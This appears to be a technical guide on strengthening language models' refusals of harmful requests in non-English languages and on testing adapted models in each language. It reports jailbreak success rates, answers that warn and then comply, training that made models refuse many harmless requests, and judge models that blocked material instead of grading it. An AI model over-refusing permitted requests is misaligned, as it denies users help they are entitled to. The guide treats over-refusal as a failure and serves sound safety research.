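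Two other approaches are less suitable for now. Adding the original refusal direction back into the trained Tiny Aya cut flagged Korean answers from 21.2% to 1.2% on a smaller set of requests, but the model then refused a quarter of harmless requests. Source-Shielded Updates kept English safety scores almost unchanged, but its developers did not report safety in other languages.

Mixing is the easier repair to try first for a team that knows its data is harmless, because it needs only a few dozen refusals and no change to the training program. SafeGrad is worth the extra work if the team isn't sure its data is harmless, or if the model trained on the mixed data refuses too many ordinary questions. A health service would notice such refusals quickly, since many of its users' legitimate questions are about overdoses, poisons and self-harm.

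## Adding safety training in the target language

When a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in the target language, the team adapting it has to strengthen its refusals in that language. The options range from adding a few lines to the prompt to retraining a few thousand selected neurons, and they need very different data.

### A safety prompt or English training data

Adding safety instructions to the prompt requires no training data. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English, and the safety instructions generally helped.

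Fine-tuning was far less predictable. English safety data sometimes brought no improvement in Italian, and it made some models worse. Training on both English and Italian data repeatedly did worse than the other methods. Italian has plenty of text online, so a shortage of pretraining data is an unlikely explanation. A team should try a prompt first and then check whether adding fine-tuning helps.

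*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduced refusal data in 12 European languages and reported a more encouraging result with DPO. Training on English preference pairs alone did not make models safe in the other languages, even against kinds of harm that the English pairs covered. Multilingual pairs could improve safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. Refusals seem to depend more on examples in the target language than helpfulness does, since English preference pairs had worked about as well as translated ones for helpfulness in Finnish.

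### Learning to refuse in Singlish

If a model already refuses some requests in the target language, the team can mix those refusals into its training data. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) wanted to make a SEA-LION model safer, but it produced few such refusals. This variant of Llama 3 8B had no explicit safety training and refused only 9.3% of toxic prompts in Singlish, an English-based creole of Singapore with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

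They built prompts from posts on a local forum and Singapore-based subreddits. GPT-4o wrote refusals to the toxic prompts, using a list of offensive Singlish terms. They kept SEA-LION's own answers to the harmless prompts. They trained each model with LoRA on 25,000 examples, using SFT, DPO or KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization).

Unlike DPO, KTO needs no pairs, only single answers, each marked good or bad. It takes the same log-ratio r that DPO computes for each answer and compares it with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its frozen copy:

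- good answer: loss = λ × [1 − σ(β × (r − z))]
- bad answer: loss = λ × [1 − σ(β × (z − r))]

The weight λ can differ between good and bad answers. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and z = 1, a good answer with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1) ≈ 0.48. A bad answer with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.4) ≈ 0.40. Neither calculation uses the other answer, so KTO can train on a harmless prompt that has one good reply and no bad one.

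The table shows the results on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless Singlish prompts that the models had not seen in training. Automatic classifiers judged the answers.

| Training | Toxic prompts: toxic answers (%) | Toxic prompts: refusals (%) | Harmless prompts: refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
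| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

SFT produced most of the gain. Adding KTO brought a small further gain, while DPO made the model refuse many harmless prompts, probably because of its training data. Only the toxic prompts had pairs of answers, and the refusal was the preferred answer in every pair, so refusing always reduced the loss. KTO caused the same problem when it was used with toxic prompts alone. A team that prefers DPO could add harmless prompts for which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal, though Lim and colleagues did not test this.

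The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction. The real improvement may be larger. After SFT and KTO, 8.7% of answers counted as toxic and 99.6% as refusals, so at least 8.3% counted as both. Either the toxicity classifier flagged refusals that repeated offensive words, or some answers began with a refusal and then complied. Reading a few hundred of these answers would show which happened.

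The training did little harm to usefulness. Average scores on a set of general benchmarks fell by 2.9% after SFT, with or without KTO, and rose by 2.1% after KTO alone. The training also generalized to ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, where toxic answers fell from 19.5% to 5.9%.

Singlish suits this method because a model trained mostly on English can already process much of it, and the forums supplied thousands of real posts. A team working on Hausa could use it too, but would probably have to write or translate many of the prompts.

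### Harms that only locals recognise

Singaporean forum posts contain insults that an English safety dataset would lack. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to study such local harms separately in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and label each one as global or local. A global harm, such as a request for help hiring a hitman, is harmful anywhere, while recognising a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge, such as knowing that a word is an ethnic slur.

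They trained Aya 23 8B in six of the languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. A larger model generated variations of 100 of the human prompts per language, and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to each. These safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest was general preference data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training with different kinds of safety examples. The original model's rates, calculated from the reductions the paper reports, were about 26% on local prompts and 36% on global ones.

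| Method and test prompts | Global examples | Local examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, local prompts | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| SFT, global prompts | 12.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| SFT then DPO, local prompts | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| SFT then DPO, global prompts | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

Training on examples of only global or only local harm reduced both kinds. Local examples worked best even on global prompts, and their advantage was clearest after DPO. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general notion of harm, but they do not explain why adding global examples to the local ones made the results worse.

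Safety training did not make the model less helpful here. In 71% of general requests, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with SFT and DPO to those from the original model, although the trained model's translations were slightly worse. With DPO alone, the win rate was only 48% and more answers were harmful, so SFT was a useful first step, as it was for Singlish.

Native speakers judged about twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did. On a sample of prompts, they rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, and 30.5% after SFT and DPO. GPT-4 rated 30.8% and 14.4% harmful. Both rates fell by roughly half, so the training clearly helped, but native speakers, who are best placed to judge, still found almost a third of the answers harmful.

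Later work gives reason for less optimism. The European refusal study showed that transfer from global to local harms within a set of trained languages does not imply transfer to languages without safety data. Localised prompts can also expose failures that generic ones miss. The Aya 23 experiment included no low-resource languages. The team collected prompts in Serbian and Filipino but did not train on them because the model does not cover those languages.

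### Adapting examples before translating them

An English safety dataset still covers the same subjects after translation. A model trained on American insults translated into Thai learns about American prejudices, but its training data lacks the insults that Thai users write. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this automatically for Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese.

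1. One model separates examples tied to a culture from general ones. A question about how to rob a house needs no adaptation.
2. Another model rewrites the cultural examples, still in English, for the target culture. A request for a joke about Jews might become one for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikhs, in the Indian version.
3. Four models check whether each rewritten example is still harmful or harmless, as the original was.
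4. A translation program translates it, and filters remove examples whose safety label changes when the program translates them back.

The team used this data to train a guard model. Adding a guard is another option when an assistant refuses too little, and it leaves the assistant unchanged. They scored the guard with F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that it flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. An English guard built on the same Llama model averaged 64.2 across the tests. Training on translated data raised the average to 81.7, and training on culturally adapted data raised it to 82.8.

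Translation therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. Many of the tests were translations from English, which might hide the benefit of adaptation. But on the native-written prompts from the *Prism* study, adaptation also added only 1.1 points. The adaptation was sometimes superficial, and in some cases the model returned the text unchanged.

The method also starts from harms that someone has already recorded in English. It can replace one ethnic slur with another, but it is unlikely to produce an example about the toxic local products that a model recommended to Hausa speakers. Local people have to write the examples for harms of that kind. The *Prism* experiment needed only 50 local prompts per language to start, so a small project can do this.

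### Copying the gap between safe and unsafe answers

Translated refusals can be awkward or wrong, particularly in low-resource languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, therefore use the model's own English behaviour as a guide. Their method, Multilingual reward gaP Optimization, begins by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer y_s to an unsafe answer y_u:

gap = (1/|y_s|) × log π(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) × log π(y_u | x),

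where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The typical token of a safe answer was thus about 4.9 times as probable as that of an unsafe one in English (e^1.58), but only 1.05 times in Swahili. Llama failed to refuse 9% of the harmful requests in English and 57% in Swahili.

MPO trains the model to bring the target-language gap up to the English one:

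loss = (β × gap_target − gap_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖².

The English gap is computed with a frozen copy of the original model. In the second term, h is the model's internal representation of the English request and h_ref is the frozen copy's, so the term discourages changes to how the model represents English. DPO always rewards a larger gap between the two answers, even if the translations are poor, whereas MPO stops increasing the gap once it reaches the target for that pair.

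Safety training in the target language needs little data. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English pairs of safe and unsafe answers and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for a total of 700 pairs. General ability changed little after training. Llama's average knowledge score in the six languages fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, and its maths score rose from 40.1% to 44.7%.

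MPO can transfer only the safety behavior the model already has in English. If the English safety training is weak, or leads the model to treat a local harm as harmless, the English reward gap between safe and unsafe responses is a poor target for the other language.

### Training only the neurons that refuse

Two methods from 2026 change less than 1% of the weights. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for neurons in the attention layers that matter for refusing. They measure how much the model's output changes without each neuron, using 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests paired with answers. They count a neuron as a safety neuron if it ranks in the top 3% for the harmful set but not for the ordinary set.

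They then train only the English safety neurons, using the 802 English refusals and their translations. They want harmful requests in Bengali to activate the neurons that already produce refusals in English. This method is almost the reverse of Source-Shielded Updates, which freezes the weights that English relies on.

Miao and colleagues, who linked refusals to connections shared with English, built a similar method on that finding. They choose neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer and keep those connected to safety neurons in the next layer. Two neurons count as connected if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if disturbing one changes the other. Training again uses English refusals and translations.

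The table comes from their comparison on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. It shows the percentage of requests for which GPT-4o judged the attack successful.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: Korean / Bengali / Swahili | Gemma 2 9B: Korean / Bengali / Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 / 49.5 / 37.8 | 14.6 / 20.3 / 14.6 |
| SFT | 31.4 / 31.8 / 39.4 | 13.0 / 23.2 / 12.4 |
| DPO | 15.9 / 22.9 / 37.1 | 10.8 / 23.8 / 13.3 |
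| MPO | 4.8 / 12.4 / 10.8 | 7.0 / 16.5 / 7.9 |
| Shared neurons | 4.1 / 10.0 / 8.7 | 4.1 / 4.1 / 5.4 |
| Shared pathways | 2.0 / 10.8 / 5.7 | 1.6 / 4.1 / 2.9 |

MPO clearly beats SFT and DPO trained on the same pairs, and the difference is largest in Swahili, where DPO hardly helped Llama. The lead of the neuron and pathway methods over MPO is less certain, because they used 802 requests per language and MPO probably had only 100 pairs. The figures for SFT, DPO and MPO match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal, so they probably come from the models trained on 100 pairs per language.

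Ordinary LoRA may be nearly as good. In another comparison by Miao and colleagues, averaged over 12 languages, LoRA and the pathway method both reduced successful attacks on Gemma 2 to 2.5%. On Llama 3.1, LoRA reduced them to 5.9% and the pathway method to 5.0%. The gap was wide only on Qwen3 8B, with 24.9% for LoRA and 8.3% for the pathway method. Zhang and colleagues report much worse results for LoRA, but the two LoRA scores in their table are the same for Gemma and Llama, which looks like a copying error. They also found that training all the weights on refusals alone cut Gemma's knowledge score from 79.0% to 12.9%, while training the safety neurons left it at 79.4%.

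Training on English refusals alone was again unreliable. On AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests, the rate of successful attacks on Gemma 2 rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in the neuron study but fell from 3.8% to 1.2% in the pathway study. The two studies trained different neurons and averaged over different languages, but a team cannot know in advance which result it would get.

A language may still benefit from safety data in other non-English languages. Zhang and colleagues left one language at a time out of the safety training and tested Llama on it. On MultiJail, successful attacks fell from 55.9% to 14.0% in Nepali and from 72.9% to 15.2% in Bengali, without any safety data in the language tested. The initial Bengali rate is much higher than in the table above, so scores are not comparable between the studies, but a fall this large is hard to dismiss. A team that cannot safely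 translate refusals into its language could train on several other languages and test what carries over.

### Editing weights without a training run

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate the change to the safety neurons directly. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model and find the weight change Δ that minimises

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖X_safe Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

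X holds the neurons' inputs for harmful requests in the target languages, and D is the difference between the activity these inputs produce and the activity English produces. The first term reduces this difference, the second limits the effect on harmless requests, whose inputs are in X_safe, and the third keeps the change small. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no training steps, only example requests without answers.

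In Bengali, MPO did better than the edit on all five Qwen models tested, while the edit did better on both Llama models. A guard model flagged 98 of 313 Bengali answers from the original Qwen2.5 7B, 60 after the edit and 25 after MPO. For Llama 3.2 3B, it flagged 110 answers from the original model, 65 after the edit and 91 after MPO. The edit also raised the number of flagged Hebrew answers from that model, from 39 to 46. Applying both methods gave the fewest flagged Bengali answers on six of the seven models, with 11 on Qwen2.5 7B and 58 on Llama 3.2 3B, so a team that has already used MPO has good reason to try adding the edit.

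*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a loss to existing safety training to reward consistent behaviour across languages. Like the other methods, this one aims to reduce the need for data in each target language.

These results do not cover the languages that need help most. They include Bengali, Swahili and Nepali, which are harder cases than Italian, but not Tajik, Bashkir, Amharic or Somali. Methods that strengthen a shared refusal mechanism assume that the model can recognise a harmful request in the language, and the probe results make that doubtful for Amharic.

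### How many harmless requests to lose

Most users ask harmless questions, so even a modest rate of mistaken refusals can outweigh the benefit of blocking toxic requests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 Singlish requests are toxic. At the rates Lim and colleagues measured, the model trained with SFT and KTO would refuse nearly all the toxic requests and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The model trained with SFT and DPO would refuse just as many toxic requests but also 2,376 harmless ones.

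The newer methods need the same scrutiny. Miao and colleagues tested theirs on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. After pathway training, Llama's refusal rate fell from 6.4% to 4.0%, but Qwen3's rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. They report only one figure per model, so we can't tell whether refusals of harmless requests rose more in Bengali or Swahili than in other languages.

A team with a chat model and little safety data can reasonably start with a safety prompt, then train with LoRA on a few hundred translated refusals and at least as many harmless requests with helpful answers. Some of the harmless requests should sound dangerous, and native speakers should correct the translations and add examples of local harms. If the model still answers too many harmful requests, the team can run MPO on the same translated prompts once each has a safe and an unsafe answer. The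 neuron and pathway methods require more specialised work and are worth trying when LoRA fails, as it did on Qwen3.

How cautious the model should be depends on its use. A customer service model can decline a question about poisons, but one used by a health service has to help a parent whose child has swallowed a pesticide.

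## Testing the adapted model in every language it will serve

Any stage of adaptation can damage a model, and a single score at the end does not show which stage caused the damage. A team should therefore run the same tests on the original model, the model after each training stage, and the version it plans to release. A team adapting a model to Swahili, for example, needs results in Swahili, English, a related language it did not train on (such as Chichewa), and an unrelated language (such as Amharic). It also needs results in any other language its users write in.

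### Four measures in each language

| Measure | What to give the model | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Exam questions, instructions that a program can check, requests that need a written answer | Lost instruction following or language confusion behind a steady exam score |
| Culture | Questions about local life that don't name the country, answered in writing | Foreign habits in fluent prose, or multiple-choice gains near chance that come from learning the format |
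| Harmful requests | Translated requests and others by local writers | Refusals lost in a language absent from the training data |
| Harmless requests | Requests that resemble the harmful ones | Ordinary questions refused after safety training |

Base models and chat models need different scoring methods. Dorkin and colleagues scored base models by the probability assigned to each answer option, and chat models by their written answers. A chat model may open with a polite preamble or a refusal, so its first-token probabilities can be a poor guide to its answer. Because the two methods give different scores, a team should compare each adapted model with the original model of the same type, base or chat.

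Harmful and harmless requests are most informative in pairs, because a model that reacts only to an alarming topic will treat both requests in a pair alike. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, translated into seven African languages. For example, it pairs a request for a guide to cheating in online exams with one for a guide to getting an edge in them. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages. A model wrote two harmful and two harmless requests for each local scenario, and native speakers labelled them.

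Answers to harmful requests need at least three labels (refused, helped and off target), as in the Somali study. Across the 16 models that Akinode and colleagues list, the average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages. Harmful help rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while off-target answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

Azime and colleagues also used a model judge to score language quality. In African languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 out of 100 for handling risk and 8.4 for language quality, compared with 76.0 and 74.1 in English. As in Somali, its safety results may change once adaptation improves its writing.

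### Native tests and translated tests

Dorkin and colleagues preferred tests written in Estonian to translated ones. The usual evidence for this preference comes from Chinese. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models' rankings on tests with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers. Human translation barely improved the rank correlation, which was 0.47 for a machine-translated version of MMLU and 0.49 for a human-translated one. The correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, which consists of questions from real Chinese exams.

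That result covers only one language, and with 30 models the margin of error around 0.47 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Translated tests of science (0.82) and maths (0.86) also agreed with Chinese users better than the native exams did. Writing a test in the target language does not guarantee that its scores will match users' judgements. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a slight to moderate negative correlation between users' rankings and scores on INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions written in their original languages.

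The subject of the questions seems to matter at least as much as who wrote them. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on translated MMLU and on seven native test sets in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured how closely the model rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.89 for Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, but 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events.

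Strong models do well on most tests, which inflates such figures. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score still helped predict the native one after they accounted for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did for four of the seven sets, including a quiz from Norway's public broadcaster. The evidence was weaker for two sets and absent for the Swedish facts. That was the only set that required written answers, which may partly explain the result.

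These studies rank different models, but a team adapting a model mainly wants to know how that model has changed. A translated exam is more useful for detecting change than for ranking models, because its mistranslations are the same before and after training. It still cannot detect a loss of knowledge that its questions don't cover. Translated questions are therefore acceptable for physics or arithmetic, but local people should write the questions about customs and many of the harmful requests.

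*TukaBench* supports this for safety. Across the seven African languages, GPT-4o gave harmful help on 15.0% of requests that were plain translations and 28.1% of those that writers had first adapted to African settings. In English, the adaptation raised the rate from 3% to 23%. Much of the difference therefore came from the content of the adapted requests.

### Language models as judges

Testing five versions of a model in four languages on four measures, with 100 answers for each combination, produces 8,000 answers to mark. Most teams will want a language model to do much of this marking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. Eight reported no check of the judge, and others checked it only in some of the languages they used it for. One built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only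 in English.

Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each language to label about 250 answers as refused, helped or off target. The table shows the percentage of answers on which three model judges matched the speakers' majority label.

| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
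| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| Opus 5 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 60.1 |

Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5 did better than GPT-4.1 in every language except Swahili. In Amharic, even the best judge disagreed with the speakers on more than a third of the answers.

How often an LLM judge disagrees with human annotators depends only partly on a language's resources. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, judge and human labels differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the judge often accepted. Each language also had few annotators, so some of the variation may come from differences between annotators.

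Other studies report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual reviewers across 12 South Asian languages. A 2025 study of judges' consistency by Fu and Liu, cited in the survey of judges, found a much lower kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages. Neither larger judges nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

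Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, but those totals don't show whether they marked the same answers. In the same study, two judges graded Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests in Swahili. They nearly agreed on the number of unsafe answers (129 and 133), but one called 94 answers invalid and the other 71.

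Azime and colleagues also found that several models they tried as judges blocked unsafe material instead of grading it. Specialised guard models are not an easy alternative, since nearly half of those they tested scored 53.1 or less out of 100 at separating harmful from harmless requests in African languages.

A team can use a machine-translated set of graded answers to choose between judges. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers Basque and Spanish, found that such a set ranked judges in much the same way as a professionally corrected one. To check whether the chosen judge is good enough, native speakers should label at least 100 answers per language, half from the original model and half from the adapted one, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Both halves are needed because a judge can overstate the change between the two models, as the guard model's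 flags did for Tiny Aya in Korean.

### How many requests to use

Suppose the original model gives unsafe answers to a share p₁ of harmful requests and the adapted one to a share p₂. If each model answers a separate random set of requests, the number needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that when nothing has changed the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means the test detects a real change of this size four times in five. For a rise from 5% to 8%,

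n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055.

For a rise from 5% to 18%, about the size of the one in Tiny Aya's Korean answers, the required number of requests is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1476) / 0.13² ≈ 91. A test with 100 requests can therefore detect a large decline but will usually miss a moderate one. The same limit applies to the 100 harmless requests per language in *TukaBench*.

Giving both models the same requests usually reduces the number. Some requests are easy to refuse and others hard, and this variation cancels out when each request is compared with itself. If b is the share of requests whose answers change from safe to unsafe, and c the share that change the other way, then

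n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 428 requests when b = 4% and c = 1%. If the two models' answers were unrelated, b would be 7.6% and c 4.6%, and the formula would give 1,055 again. The *AfriGuard* test set has about 500 harmful requests per language, enough for the first case but not the second.

An inaccurate judge sharply raises the number of requests needed. If a judge flags 60% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones, a true rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 8% appears as a rise from 7.75% to 9.4%, and an unpaired test needs about 4,500 requests per model to detect it. Paying native speakers to mark a smaller, paired set may well cost less than collecting that many good requests in Chichewa.

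The plan also involves 16 comparisons, four measures in each of four languages. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. A team should name its two or three most important comparisons in advance and repeat any other comparison that raises an alarm, using new requests.

### Repeating the training

Testing with more requests measures one trained model more precisely. But training again with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's added matrices, produces a model that may behave differently. Suppose three runs raise the rate of unsafe answers by 2, 4 and 9 percentage points. The average is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14, and even 10,000 requests per run would barely narrow it.

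Testing a particular model is enough to decide whether to release it. Several seeds are needed to conclude that a dataset or method caused a change, or that one recipe is safer than another. Hawkins and colleagues and Nikkumbh and colleagues both used three, which is a sensible minimum when the budget allows. Azime and colleagues list the lack of systematic tests with more seeds as a limitation of their fine-tuning results.

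### Where ready-made tests run out

For many languages, a team will find few safety tests to start from. Yong and colleagues counted safety papers at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for language research. In 2020, six papers covered only English and one covered at least one other language. In 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered at least one other language. The share covering other languages grew, but the gap widened from 5 papers to 83.

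Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared only about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages appear mostly in papers that compare many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Such papers rarely produce a test that reflects the harms of one society. Lemofouet and colleagues found only three benchmarks for African languages, one of them mainly about truthfulness. There are now also *TukaBench* and *AfriGuard*.

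Where no tests exist, *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) suggests measuring translation quality first. A model that translates a language badly will probably do other tasks in that language badly too. The link is weaker for maths and for native exam questions, so a good translation score only shows which languages to test more closely.

Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of the English-only papers do not name the language studied, so a method described as safe may have no evidence behind it in any other language. An average across languages can also hide a low score in one of them. In one set of results they re-examined, the chat model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness over its ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against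 70.1). A team should therefore set a pass mark for each language and tell users which languages it has not tested.
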